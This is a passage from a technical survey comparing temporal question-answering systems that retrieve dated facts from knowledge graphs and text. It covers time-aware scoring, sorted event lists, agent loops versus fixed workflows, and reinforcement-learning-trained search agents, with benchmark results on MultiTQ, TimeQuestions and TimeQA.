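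where $\tau$ is a constant that Qian and colleagues set to 0.01. With so small a value, tiny differences in similarity count for a lot. If the correct fact scores 0.80 and a single wrong one scores 0.78, the fraction is 0.88. With $\tau = 1$ it would be 0.505, hardly better than a tie. Two sentences that differ only in their dates start out with almost the same similarity, so the training has to work with small gaps like this.

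Qian and colleagues report that their trained model, with 0.7 billion parameters, found the answers more often than an untrained model with 4 billion. The difference was small on simple question types and much larger on types such as "after first", where the second search has to use a date from the first.

### Adding a score for time

Training does not guarantee that a fact from the wrong side of the anchor stays off the list, so Qian and colleagues add a second score that depends only on the date. For a "before" question with the anchor date $t_q$, a fact with date $t$ gets

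$$\phi_t = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{t_q - t}{\max(t_q - t)} & \text{if } t < t_q \\[2ex] -100 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They combine this with the similarity $s$ in a weighted sum:

$$\phi = 0.2\,s + 0.8\,\phi_t$$

Suppose the question is who last visited Iraq before 11 June 2010, and the search has found three visits, which are invented for this example. The largest gap between that date and a visit before it is 10 days.

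| Invented fact | Similarity | Time score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visited Iraq on 10 June | 0.80 | 1 − 1/10 = 0.90 | 0.16 + 0.72 = 0.88 |
| B visited Iraq on 1 June | 0.90 | 1 − 10/10 = 0 | 0.18 + 0 = 0.18 |
| C visited Iraq on 12 June | 0.92 | −100 | 0.18 − 80 = −79.8 |

Similarity alone would rank C first and A last. The combined score correctly ranks A first, and the penalty of 100 rules out C however similar its wording is.

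The result depends on which facts are used to find the maximum time gap, and the paper is ambiguous about this. The example assumes that only the facts found by the search are used. If the whole database is used, which starts on 1 January 2005, the maximum gap is 1,987 days. A's time score is then 0.9995 and B's is 0.9950, so B's higher similarity ranks it above A, 0.976 to 0.960. On that reading, the time score removes facts from the wrong side of the anchor but barely affects the order of the rest. Both A and B would probably still reach the model, which receives 20 facts.

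A preference for dates near the anchor suits questions that pair "before" with "last", since the right answer is the nearest earlier event. It suits "after" with "first" for the same reason, provided the formula for "after", which the paper does not give, reverses the direction. It would be wrong for "before" with "first", because the right answer, B, would get the lowest time score of the facts that qualify, but MultiTQ has no such questions. When a question has no selection word, such as who visited Iraq before 11 June, every earlier visitor is correct, and the score ranks recent ones higher for no good reason. Hits@1 does not reveal this because one correct name is enough.

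The best weight on time also seems to vary with the data. Qian and colleagues report a single weight, 0.8, for their four test sets. Hassani and colleagues, who search passages of text, chose the weight separately for each of three tests and got 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The 0.3 was for a test full of passages on nearly the same topic, where too much weight on time hid the differences in meaning.

Without the time score and its filter, *Plan of Knowledge* fell from 40.9% to 30.5% on Multiple questions and from 92.9% to 87.4% on Single questions, so training on altered dates was not enough by itself to reach the full scores. On TimeQuestions, the score on questions with an implicit date fell from 85.3% to 57.3%.

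### Reading the answer from a sorted list

In *TCC-RAG*, Zhang and colleagues use similarity only to match names and relations, and as a fallback when a lookup finds nothing. TCC stands for "temporal causal chain", but they use "causal" only for the order of events in time and do not claim that one event causes another.

Before any questions are asked, a program sorts the facts into three structures. The first stores all events between each pair of names. The second stores a date-sorted list for each subject and relation, such as everywhere China visited. The third stores a date-sorted list for each relation and object, such as everyone who visited Iraq.

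For the Iraq question, the system works as follows.

1. A name-recognition program and a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, each pick out the names in the question. The system matches them to names in the database by meaning if the similarity is high enough (above 0.85), and otherwise by spelling. If the two sets of matches differ, the model chooses between them.
2. Fixed rules find the ordering word "after" and the selection word "first".
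3. The model extracts the relation, "visit", and the role of each name. Iraq is the place visited, and the Danish Ministry only supplies a date. The system then picks the closest relation in the database.
4. The system looks up the Danish Ministry's visit to Iraq and takes its date, 5 January 2006. If a question states a date, it uses that instead.
5. Because the question asks for a visitor, the system opens the list of visits to Iraq.
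6. It keeps the part of the list after 5 January, and "first" selects the earliest event there, which is Straw's visit.
7. If these steps produce no facts, the system searches by similarity instead.
8. A filter removes duplicates and any facts that break the time condition, and a language model words the answer from what is left.

The model therefore has to understand the question and write the answer, but it doesn't have to compare any dates. If two visitors arrived on the same earliest day, step 6 keeps both.

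The lists also take little space and are quick to search. Linking every pair of 1,000 visits as "before" or "after" would take 499,500 links, whereas a sorted list needs 1,000 entries. A program can find the right place in the list with about ten comparisons by halving the range each time.

Other systems also use time information before or during the search. *Right Answer at the Right Time* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph of rules aligned by time and searches along it, which leaves fewer facts to consider. The search tool in *Let the Agent Search* filters by date before it ranks by similarity.

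### Results with sorted lists

With DeepSeek-Chat writing the answers, *TCC-RAG* scored 84.7% on MultiTQ overall and 69.1% on its "Multiple" questions, while *RTQA* scored 76.5% and 42.4%. The gap on "Multiple" questions is 26.7 points, which Zhang and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 62.97%.

Even with Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers, the system scored 58.0% on Multiple questions, well above *RTQA* with the much larger DeepSeek-V3, so better facts made up for a weaker model. But changing the model moved the score by 11 points, so a model can still make mistakes when given the sorted lists.

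Zhang and colleagues also report how the system did on each of its two paths.

| Path | Share of questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted lists and direct lookup | 84.46% | 91.2% |
| Similarity search, after the first path found nothing | 15.54% | 49.2% |

The second path handles fewer than one in six questions but produces about half of the wrong answers. Its errors account for 7.9% of all test questions, compared with 7.4% for the first path.

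The 42-point gap between the paths exaggerates the benefit of the lists, because the questions that reach the second path are probably harder. One can estimate by how much. When Zhang and colleagues removed the lists and used similarity search for everything, the system scored 64.7%. Assume that it still got 49.2% of the fallback questions right. Its score on the remaining questions must then have been

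$$\frac{0.647 - 0.1554 \times 0.492}{0.8446} \approx 0.675$$

By this estimate, the lists raised the score from about 68% to 91% on the questions they could handle.

On TimeQuestions, *TCC-RAG* scored 71.0% and *RTQA* 65.5%, both using the same model to write answers. *Plan of Knowledge* reports 83.2%, but its answering model had been trained on TimeQuestions. Zhang and colleagues warn that the training and test questions partly overlap, which would inflate the scores of trained models. When they ran *TimeR4* with a model that had not been trained on TimeQuestions, it scored 61.7%, compared with the 78.1% that Qian and colleagues list. Some of that drop must come from losing useful training, so the drop alone does not show how much the overlap inflates scores.

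### Scores without retrieval, and without dates

In the removal experiments, researchers either took away the search entirely, so the model had no facts to read, or kept a search but replaced the part that deals with dates. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *TKG-Thinker*. Their agent has separate search tools for facts before, after, on or between given dates, and they replaced these tools with a plain similarity search.

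| System | Change | Overall, before and after | Multiple, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RTQA* | No retrieval | 76.5% → 7.0% | 42.4% → 1.5% |
| *Plan of Knowledge* | No retrieval | 77.9% → 32.0% | 40.9% → 21.2% |
| *TKG-Thinker* | Similarity search only | 85.5% → 45.8% | 72.1% → 15.0% |
| *TCC-RAG* | Similarity search only | 84.7% → 64.7% | 69.1% → 12.7% |

(The 15.0% is the average of the scores that Jiang and colleagues give for the three Multiple types, weighted by the number of questions.)

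*Plan of Knowledge* seems to depend less on retrieval than *RTQA* does, but the difference probably comes from training. Its answering model was trained on MultiTQ questions, which raised its score to 33.9% when it answered from memory, close to the 32.0% here. *RTQA*'s answering model, DeepSeek-V3, had no such training. On questions whose answer was a date, *Plan of Knowledge* fell from 96.2% to 13.1%.

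In Qian and colleagues' removal experiments, the system scored 22.2% on Multiple questions without its plan and 21.2% without any retrieval. Without a plan, the system still makes one search, but that search added only about one point, even with the trained retriever. The search was useful only once the plan had supplied a date.

The experiments with similarity search gave similar results on Multiple questions. *TKG-Thinker* got 15.0% and *TCC-RAG* 12.7%, and Qian and colleagues list 15.5% for a basic system that searches once by similarity. *RTQA* without its splitting step got a somewhat higher 21.4%, perhaps because it passes 50 facts to a strong model. In all four cases, nearly all the facts the model received were about the right kind of event, so most of the loss must come from facts with the wrong dates.

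Results by question type fit this explanation. The table gives Jiang and colleagues' figures for their system with and without the date tools.

| Type | With date tools | Similarity search only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 93.9% | 46.6% |
| Before/After | 85.1% | 45.6% |
| First/Last | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Equal Multi | 79.2% | 20.5% |
| After First | 67.8% | 13.3% |
| Before Last | 72.9% | 13.9% |

Scores on First/Last questions hardly fell. A typical one asks when the Chancellor of the Exchequer first visited China. Because the question names both parties to the event, a similarity search can collect every matching fact by name, and the model picks the earliest. All the other question types use a date to decide which facts count, and their scores fell by at least 39 points.

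Jiang and colleagues had trained their model to use the date tools, so part of the loss may come from unfamiliar search results. *TCC-RAG* involves no such training, and its score on Multiple questions fell just as heavily, so this is a minor factor at most. Removing its filter, the last step before the model answers, had far less effect than removing the lists. Without the filter, the score on Multiple questions fell from 69.1% to 66.4%, and the score on Single questions barely changed.

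### More facts can mean worse answers

If a search often misses the right fact, an obvious remedy is to return more facts, which Gong and colleagues tried with *RTQA*. Recall is the share of the relevant facts or answers that the search finds.

| Facts given to the model | Recall | Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.5% | 70.4% |
| 20 | 62.4% | 73.8% |
| 30 | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| 40 | 69.5% | 76.2% |
| 50 | 71.8% | 77.8% |
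| 60 | 74.0% | 76.0% |

Recall rose each time more facts were added, but accuracy peaked at 50 facts. Gong and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant facts that interfere with the model's reasoning. This matches the results of *Test of Time*, where models did worse on longer lists of facts even though the lists always contained the answer.

Accuracy is higher than recall at every length, probably because many MultiTQ questions have several correct answers. A search that finds two of the five correct answers to a question has a recall of 40%, but the model needs only one of them to score under Hits@1.

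The drop at 60 facts is weak evidence by itself. The score for 50 facts is 77.8% in this table and 76.5% on the full test, so the table probably comes from a sample. Gong and colleagues used 1,000 random questions for another comparison. If they did the same here, the drop is 18 questions.

However, two other systems also did worse beyond a certain number of facts. *Plan of Knowledge* did best with 20 facts and slightly worse with 25, although the longer list contained the answer more often. *TKG-Thinker* did best with 15 facts per search, and beyond that its scores fell more sharply on Multiple questions than on Single ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that errors build up on Multiple questions because they need several searches, each of which adds irrelevant facts.

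The best number of retrieved facts ranges from 15 to 50. The two systems that peak at lower numbers use models of about 7 billion parameters, while *RTQA* uses DeepSeek-V3. Larger models can probably cope with more irrelevant facts. Search quality also matters because a search that ranks the right fact near the top can return fewer facts.

A date-sorted list largely avoids the trade-off because it can exclude the facts that break the condition while keeping the answer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the model received four facts. Their system used an average of 605 input tokens per question, compared with 1,404 for *RTQA*. Their system was slightly slower, at 2.1 seconds against 1.8, mostly because of the two-way check on names.

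### Wrong names, missing facts and sparse data

Exact lookup moves the difficulty to the first step, matching the words in the question to the database. When Zhang and colleagues had the model extract names, relation and time words all at once instead of in stages, the overall score fell from 84.7% to 77.8%. The score fell more on Single questions (8.7 points) than on Multiple ones (3.8 points).

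A wrong match is hard to detect. Suppose the system matches "Danish Ministry" to another ministry, which visited Iraq on 7 January. It cuts the list at that date, finds Obama's visit of 8 January, and answers Obama. Because the list is not empty, the system does not fall back on similarity search. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback does not catch results that are wrong but not empty.

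Relations can cause the same kind of error. Political events in this database often appear in two forms, as in "Papandreou made a visit to China" and "China hosted a visit from Papandreou". The system opens the list for only one relation, so it could miss a visit recorded only in the other form. It also looks up the anchor event under the same relation as the answer. That works for "After the Danish Ministry, who was the first to visit Iraq?", where both events are visits, but it would not work for a question about the first visitor after Denmark criticised Iraq, because the anchor is a criticism.

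Missing facts are a problem for every system that relies on a database, and Qian and colleagues name them as a subject for future work. The effect depends on which fact is missing. Without the Danish visit, *TCC-RAG* would have no anchor date, so its list would come back empty and it would try a similarity search. Without Straw's visit, it would find the anchor, cut the list correctly and answer Obama, with no sign that the answer was wrong.

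An empty list could serve as a warning that the system's answer may be wrong. The system answers these questions anyway and gets 49.2% of them right. This fallback raises the overall Hits@1 score, which does not penalize wrong answers, from 77.0% to 84.7%. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, which deducts points for wrong answers, the system should leave these questions blank whenever the test sets a confidence threshold above about 49%.

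Sorted lists are also less useful where the data are sparse. If a database has only one visit to a country, the list has one entry, with nothing to sort or cut. Zhang and colleagues say that their method then reduces to looking up a single fact. Qian and colleagues say that events in TimeQuestions are so sparse that a direct search often finds the right fact without a plan. Removing the plan there lowered the overall score only from 83.2% to 82.4%. When lists are this short, one missing record can leave a list empty, and the system has to fall back on similarity search.

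## Fixed steps compared with models that choose their own

*RTQA*, *SCoP* and *TCC-RAG* all follow steps that people wrote in advance, so a wrong name or date from an early step can carry through to the answer. An agent picks its own next step, so it can try another search if one returns the wrong kind of event. It can also repeat searches without making progress or stop too soon. Several papers from 2026 compare the two designs and reach different conclusions about how much of a model's process people should set in advance.

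### One search tool, two ways of using it

The most direct comparison comes from *Let the Agent Search*, published in March 2026. Its agent, AT2QA, runs the model DeepSeek-V3.2 in a loop with one search tool. The model writes a thought, sends a search, reads up to ten facts, and then either searches again or answers, with a limit of 20 rounds. For each search, the model can set a time window, fix the subject, object or relation, and request results in date order.

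One published run answers the question "Who was the first to visit France after Stephen Williams?"

1. The agent searches for Williams's visit and finds it on 11 December 2015.
2. It asks for visits to France from 12 December onwards, in date order. The results include official statements and a trip to China, but no visit to France.
3. It searches again with France fixed as the place visited and "make a visit" as the relation. This returns Williams's visit and one by Andreas Lubitz on 26 December.
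4. It checks that nobody came between those dates, and answers Lubitz.

A fixed workflow would probably have passed the useless results of step 2 to the model that writes the answer. The agent's answer matches the reference, but the database must be wrong, because Lubitz, the pilot who crashed a Germanwings airliner in the French Alps, died in that crash in March 2015.

To test whether the loop or the search tool produced the gains, the team rebuilt *RTQA*, which splits a question into a tree of sub-questions, and gave it the same tool. Without search, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.0% on MultiTQ.

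| Search tool | *RTQA*'s fixed steps | AT2QA |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search only | 76.2% | 79.1% |
| With all filters and date sorting | 76.7% | 84.4% |
| The same, plus three chosen examples | – | 88.7% |

The date features helped the agent most. Adding only the time window to similarity search raised the agent's score by 2.6 points, and adding only date sorting raised it by 2.3. The filters on names and relations added less than a point each.

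The three examples are the model's own attempts at training questions. It tries the questions several times, and a program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer. The model ranks these by how much another model could learn from them, and the program keeps the three that most improve the score on a separate set of questions. *RTQA* has its own handmade examples but did not get these three, so the like-for-like comparison is 84.4% against 76.7%.

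### How much of the gain comes from autonomy

AT2QA's main advantage is that it makes good use of date filters. With the full tool, it scores 8.2 points higher than RTQA does with similarity search alone. The agent loop alone accounts for 2.9 of those points and the better tool alone for 0.5. The other 4.8 appear only when the agent has the full tool. The team credits autonomy because the better tool helped the fixed workflow so little, but the table supports only the narrower claim about date filters.

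*RTQA* gained only half a point from date tools. A workflow that used them well should have gained more, since they accounted for about 40 points of the score of *TKG-Thinker*, the agent that Jiang and colleagues trained. *RTQA*'s steps were designed for plain similarity search, and the rebuilt version probably set the filters badly or rarely.

*SCoP* is a better comparison because its fixed steps are designed to filter by date. It scored 82.5% with Qwen2.5-14B, a far smaller model than DeepSeek-V3.2. When Guo and colleagues compared models, its Single and Multiple scores, weighted by their share of the test, averaged about 87% with DeepSeek-V3 and 90% with Gemini 3 Flash. A fixed workflow can therefore do about as well as AT2QA with its examples. *TCC-RAG* also reached 84.7% with fixed steps, though Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with these agents.

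Guo and colleagues got the opposite result in their own test, which compared *SCoP* with ReAct, the standard loop of thought, action and result, on questions about time periods. Both systems used Qwen2.5-14B, the same embedding model and at most 20 facts.

| Facts the question needs | *SCoP* (fixed steps) | ReAct (agent) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| Two | 79.5% | 57.6% |
| Three | 67.3% | 49.9% |
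| All questions | 76.1% | 63.1% |

The ReAct agent had only similarity search, while *SCoP* could filter by date, so this test disadvantaged the agent, as the other test disadvantaged the workflow. In both experiments, the system that could filter effectively by date won. Effective date filtering explains these results better than a general advantage for either design.

### When the decisive fact first appears

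An appendix to *Let the Agent Search* offers separate evidence that the agent recovers from mistakes. It covers the Multiple questions that AT2QA answered correctly in more than three rounds, and reports when a fact needed for the answer first appeared. In about 32% of them, the fact appeared only in the second half of the run, which the paper interprets as self-correction. In the rest, the agent kept searching after it had the fact, which the paper interprets as self-checking.

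Self-correction is only one reason the decisive fact can appear late. On an "after first" question, the agent can't look for the right visitor until it has the anchor's date. In the France example, the decisive fact turned up in the third search. The first search was necessary and only the second was a mistake that the agent corrected, but the measure counts both as delay.

The sample also excludes wrong answers, so it does not show how often long searches failed. The appendix attributes the continued searching to "Multiple" questions requiring several answers, but in MultiTQ the label means that a question has several time conditions.

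AT2QA's score rose steeply as its round limit increased, passing 78% at eight rounds and peaking at about 19 rounds. Most of the gain came early, so a few extra searches help the agent, but very long searches add little.

### Training a small model to search

AT2QA needs a very large model. Other teams train small models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question several times and training makes the better attempts more likely.

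*Temp-R1*, from January 2026, lets Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, choose its own steps. The model must first write a plan, then decides when to search, filter and rank, marking each action with its own label. It filters by copying out the facts that meet the time condition and ranks by writing them in date order, without a separate program to do either.

For example, one question asks which country South Sudan first used conventional military force against after using it against Ethiopia. The model finds the date of the Ethiopian event, 6 January 2012, and searches for later ones. From 30 results it copies out two clashes with Sudan, on 29 and 26 February, sorts them by date and answers Sudan.

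Earlier search agents did all this reasoning in one undivided block of text. One of them, Search-R1, scored 35.2% on MultiTQ with a 7-billion-parameter model. TempAgent gave GPT-4 Turbo ten date-aware tools and no extra training, and scored 70.2% overall but 31.6% on questions in the "Multiple" category. *RTQA* scored higher on both measures with fixed steps, so choosing its own steps and having date tools were not enough for that older model to beat a fixed procedure.

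*Temp-R1*'s training starts with about 1,000 worked solutions from GPT-4o, which the model learns to imitate. It then attempts each practice question five times. An attempt earns $r_i = 1$ if its answer is right and 0 if not, and the training strengthens or weakens it in proportion to

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the five attempts are right, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.49, so the right attempts get about +1.2 and the wrong ones about −0.8. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

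This training scheme starts with only the Multiple questions and adds the Single ones later, whereas most schemes start with easy questions. One search followed by an answer is usually enough for an easy question, and a model that learns this habit early stops trying the longer sequences that hard questions need.

| Version of *Temp-R1* | Overall | Single | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.0% | 88.8% | 55.0% |
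| Without the named plan, filter and rank actions | 62.0% | 72.9% | 38.8% |
| Without hard questions first | 55.6% | 75.0% | 14.3% |
| Without the worked solutions | 58.2% | 70.3% | 32.5% |

Removing the named actions lowered the score by 16 points, which is the main evidence that explicit steps help. But the order of the practice questions had an even larger effect on Multiple questions, and the version without named actions still scored far above Search-R1.

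These percentages almost certainly come from 500 questions rather than the full MultiTQ test. *CREDO* (2026), a paper on a newer trained agent that follows *Temp-R1*'s scoring method, uses a fixed set of 340 Single and 160 Multiple questions. With that set, the full system's scores correspond to 302 and 88 right answers, a total of 390, or exactly 78.0%. The other three rows fit just as well. With 500 questions, chance alone can move a score of 78% by about 3.6 points either way. *Temp-R1*'s published lead over *Plan of Knowledge* (78.0% against 77.9%) is therefore meaningless, but a 16-point loss is too large to be due to chance in which questions were picked.

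The written filter is also unreliable. For a question about which countries Oman signed agreements with after May 2015, the search returned valid agreements with Japan, Iran and Malaysia. The model copied out Japan and Iran, missed Malaysia, and answered Japan, which Hits@1 counts as correct.

### Giving credit for the steps

*TKG-Thinker* (February 2026) gives its agent date-aware search tools that make the date comparisons the *Temp-R1* model writes out. Another tool returns an event's date, which is useful for finding the anchor's date. In one "before last" case, the agent kept searching the period between its best candidate and the anchor, and changed its answer from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to Qatar and then to Japan.

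Jiang and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 solutions from GPT-4o. In the reinforcement stage they rewarded more than the final answer. Their formula and settings give these rewards:

| Final answer | Follows the required format | Search found the answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Yes or no | 1.0 |
| Right | No | Yes or no | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Yes | Yes | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Yes | No | 0.2 |
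| Wrong | No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Wrong | No | No | 0.1 |

A wrong attempt therefore gets a higher reward if it found the right fact, so the model can get better at searching before it can answer the question.

On the full MultiTQ test, this method scored 85.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, 81.0% with Llama 3 8B and 80.4% with Qwen3-4B. When Jiang and colleagues removed the planning step from the best version, its score fell to 79.6%, with drops of 14 points on "after first" questions and 12 points on "before last" questions. This is consistent with the claim in *Temp-R1* that small models benefit from writing a plan. Without the GPT-4o solutions, the score fell to 59.1%.

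*Let the Agent Search* reports that its system, AT2QA, leads the best earlier system, *Temp-R1*, by 10.7 points. The paper cites *TKG-Thinker* but leaves it out of its tables. AT2QA's lead over *TKG-Thinker* is 3.2 points, and without its three examples AT2QA scores 1.1 points lower.

Wen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Multi-hop Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Question Answering*, go further in rewarding single steps. Their model moves through the database from one name to the next. At each hop it tries $g$ continuations, and the value of a choice is the average result of the continuations that follow it:

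$$R = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{j=1}^{g} R_j$$

Suppose the model picks the correct Danish visit in the first hop, and three of four continuations reach the correct answer, Jack Straw. The first hop then earns 0.75. If only the final answers counted, the failed run would also count against that correct first hop.

This method reached 98.2% on CronQuestions, a test set of one- to three-hop questions drawn from Wikidata, compared with 95.1% when only the final answer earned a reward. On three-hop questions it scored 94.3%. Wen and colleagues did not test it on MultiTQ, and the CronQuestions result is weak evidence of how it would do there because CronQuestions is easier. Llama 3 8B with *TKG-Thinker*'s training scored 91.5% on CronQuestions and 81.0% on MultiTQ. On TimeQuestions, Wen and colleagues' method scored 59.4%, well below *TCC-RAG*'s 71.0%.

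### Small models and large ones

The findings about autonomy and explicit steps conflict less than they seem to. *Temp-R1* is an agent, since its model decides when to search and how often. Its removal experiment compares agents with and without named steps, while the AT2QA experiment compares an agent with a workflow. An agent could therefore do better than a workflow and still benefit from named steps.

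Model size probably explains much of the rest. All four models that ran AT2QA are large, and they scored between 78.9% and 84.4% without examples. Small models do badly without task-specific training. In the system from *CoSTA* (October 2026), a coordinator assigns sub-questions to workers, and one model fills every role. Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.3% in that system before training, 75.2% after imitating successful runs and 89.5% after reinforcement learning. Size still matters after training, since *Temp-R1*'s method brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 79.0% but a 1.5-billion-parameter model to only 53.2%.

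Much stronger models have not made date tools unnecessary. *CoSTA* also tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with plain similarity search on 1,000 MultiTQ questions, where they scored 82.2% and 82.0%. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.5% on the same kind of sample, using a tool that shows the events just before and after a known one. Removing that tool lowered its score to 64.8%, while replacing the coordinator and workers with a single agent lowered it only to 89.1%. Nobody has published a MultiTQ score for GPT-6 Astra with date tools, so it is unclear whether the small trained model would keep its lead.

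Trained agents may also work well on a narrower range of questions. TimelineKGQA is a pair of test sets about periods and durations. *TKG-Thinker*, trained on MultiTQ, scored 46.0% and 50.8% on them, while AT2QA scored 75.4% on both, using examples it had collected from each set. *CoSTA* was trained on these sets and reached at most 71.8% and 72.6%. It claims the best overall results on all three of its tests but does not compare itself with AT2QA.

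### Cost, loops and chance

Running AT2QA on the whole MultiTQ test cost less than $150, or under a third of a cent per question. Delay is a bigger drawback than cost, because each round needs another response from the model. The team acknowledges that the agent sometimes searches needlessly or loops when a question is ambiguous.

*Temp-R1* moves the cost to training. The GPT-4o solutions cost about $50, and the model then made about 35,000 practice runs on three graphics processors. The trained model runs on local hardware, without paid calls to another company's model. It averages 1.3 searches per Single question and 1.9 per Multiple question, so it rarely has the chance to loop.

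An agent's answers can also change from run to run. AT2QA picks its words with some randomness, and one different search can change the steps that follow. Its first attempt was right on about 84% of the 3,000 sampled questions, but when it tried each question ten times, at least one attempt was right for nearly all of them. The team takes this as proof that the model already has the ability it needs. It also means that many of its answers depend on luck. Ten attempts give a model ten chances to guess, and someone who doesn't know the answer still has to choose among them.

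In *CoSTA*'s tests on TimelineKGQA, running a single agent three times and taking the majority answer changed its score by no more than about 1.5 points.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would give the workflow and the agent the same model, search tool, examples, number of facts per search and limit on total text. The workflow's steps would need to use the date filters, as *SCoP*'s do. A third system, an agent that must plan, filter and rank under separate labels but can choose the order, would show whether explicit steps still help when the model has that freedom. Since model size seems to matter a lot, researchers would need to run all three systems with a small model and a large one, and train the small one equally for each design.

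The scoring rules would also have to match. *Let the Agent Search* reports exact matches, but according to *CREDO*, *Temp-R1*'s public code accepts an answer if it contains the correct answer or is contained in it. Under that rule, "South Sudan" could pass for "Sudan" in the question about military force. *Time is Not a Label* (2026), a paper on storing dated facts, uses a looser rule from *MemoTime* that accepts an answer when more than half of the words overlap. That rule could accept "Foreign Affairs (France)" in place of "Foreign Affairs (Belgium)", because two of the three words match.

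Finally, the test would need enough questions and repeated runs. If two systems score about 85% on separate samples of 500 questions, a gap of less than about 4.4 points could be chance. Detecting a gap of two points, roughly what AT2QA gained from date sorting alone, would take about 2,500 questions per system, or fewer if both systems answered the same ones. Running each agent several times would show how much of the remaining gap comes from randomness in its choices.

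## Evidence from documents and web search

The systems in the last three sections searched databases in which every fact has a date. Most accounts of past events are in ordinary text, where the reader may have to work out a date. A web page can also stay online long after the facts it reports have changed.

### Dates that the text only implies

*Towards Robust Temporal Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Tan, Ng and Bing, 2023) uses Elon Musk's Wikipedia page as an example. According to the page, he was born on 28 June 1971, moved to Canada at 18 and enrolled at Queen's University two years later. The page does not give the year he enrolled, so a reader has to add 18 and 2 to 1971 to get 1991.

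The Complex-TR test set draws its questions from Wikidata but gives models web pages to read, about 93,000 words per question. Annotators checked 500 of the questions and answers against the pages and accepted only 329, so the pages did not support the Wikidata answer for about a third of the sample.

Tan, Ng and Bing found that all the models they tested did significantly worse on "multi-hop" questions. We can learn little about anchor events from this result, because they count the time expressions a question relies on, not the facts needed to answer it. "What team did Kobe Bryant play for before the LA Lakers?" has one hop by their count, although a model has to find the date he joined the Lakers and then his earlier team. "Where was Lynne Bowker educated 15 years before June 2005?" is multi-hop because it combines a date with an interval.

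### AdapTime: choosing steps for each question

*AdapTime* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model three optional actions: splitting the question into smaller ones, rewriting the text as a timeline or another dated format, and checking its answer against sentences in the text. The same model, given a different instruction, acts as a planner that decides whether each action is needed. It can skip all three for simple questions.

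They tested this on 1,000 questions from each of four sets, with the text supplied. Two sets are the easy and hard questions from TimeQA, and the hard ones need more reasoning. The other two come from TempReason. One has questions with a stated date, such as where Barack Obama was educated in April 1981, and the other has questions with an anchor event, such as who chaired the Swedish People's Party of Finland after Lars Erik Taxell. The table gives the share of DeepSeek-V3's answers that exactly matched the reference.

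| Version | TimeQA easy | TimeQA hard | TempReason, stated date | TempReason, anchor event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with examples | 80.8% | 68.8% | 45.1% | 43.6% |
| Written reasoning | 85.3% | 75.6% | 44.8% | 47.0% |
| Splitting only | 84.3% | 77.0% | 46.7% | 49.3% |
| Full *AdapTime* | 85.4% | 77.7% | 48.0% | 49.8% |
| Without splitting | 85.0% | 76.8% | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Without rewriting | 84.8% | 76.5% | 46.1% | 47.6% |
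| Without checking | 84.8% | 77.2% | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| Without the planner (fixed steps) | 85.3% | 77.1% | 47.1% | 48.9% |

Splitting by itself added 5.7 points on questions with an anchor event and 1.6 on those with a stated date, which supports the paper's claim that it helps most when a date is missing. But ordinary written reasoning already provided 3.4 of those 5.7 points. Removing splitting from the full system lowered scores on the anchor questions by less than a point, whereas on MultiTQ it roughly halved scores on Multiple questions. The drop was probably smaller on the anchor questions because DeepSeek-V3 already had the text and did not need the anchor's date for a second search.

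Removing the planner, the paper's main idea, lowered the score by at most 0.9 points, or nine questions in a thousand. The planner also seems to do little separate work, judging by the published token counts. *AdapTime* used 4,874 tokens per question on average, compared with 4,345 for the plain prompt, most of which is the document. If each decision needed its own call, the model would have to reread the document every time and the total would be several times higher. *AdapTime* probably plans, splits and answers in one response, which makes it closer to a detailed instruction for written reasoning than to a system like *RTQA*.

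Smaller models did not gain from *AdapTime* on the anchor questions. Qwen3 8B scored 28.8% both with written reasoning and with *AdapTime*, and Llama 3 8B fell from 16.5% to 14.5%. Deng and colleagues also tried their method on sentences from a keyword search instead of the whole document, where it raised DeepSeek-V3's score on the anchor questions from 44.7% to 46.7%.

### Questions with several answers

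Many questions about the past have more than one answer, such as which positions a politician held after leaving a certain office. *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models* (Dumitru, V and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such questions, using infoboxes, the summary panels on Wikipedia pages. A model must list every position or team with its dates. The table gives GPT-4o mini's F1 score.

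| Question | From memory | With three infoboxes from a search | With the right infobox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor event ("after serving as …") | 0.455 | 0.713 | 0.857 |
| Stated period ("between 2000 and 2010") | 0.523 | 0.670 | 0.823 |

The anchor questions were harder when the model answered from memory, but slightly easier when it had an infobox to read. *Test of Time* similarly found that an unstated date added little difficulty when the facts were in the prompt.

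One question was which positions the Canadian politician Rob Nicholson held after he was Minister of National Defence. The model correctly listed Minister of Foreign Affairs but left out his later role as shadow justice minister. It also wrongly included the defence post and Minister of Justice, which he had held earlier. Even with the right infobox, only 83.0% of the answers GPT-4o mini listed for the anchor questions were correct, though it found 93.8% of the correct answers. Some of the wrong answers were probably still positions that "after" should have ruled out.

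The documents in this test are tables with the dates filled in, and one person's infobox usually contains both the anchor and the answer. Answering a question is therefore more like querying a database than searching a newspaper archive, and it seldom requires a second search.

### Searching text by date

Dumitru and colleagues got their best search results with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. On the original questions, which ask for a person's full list of teams or positions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.685 with BM25 and at most 0.551 with similarity search. Each question names one person, which suits keyword search.

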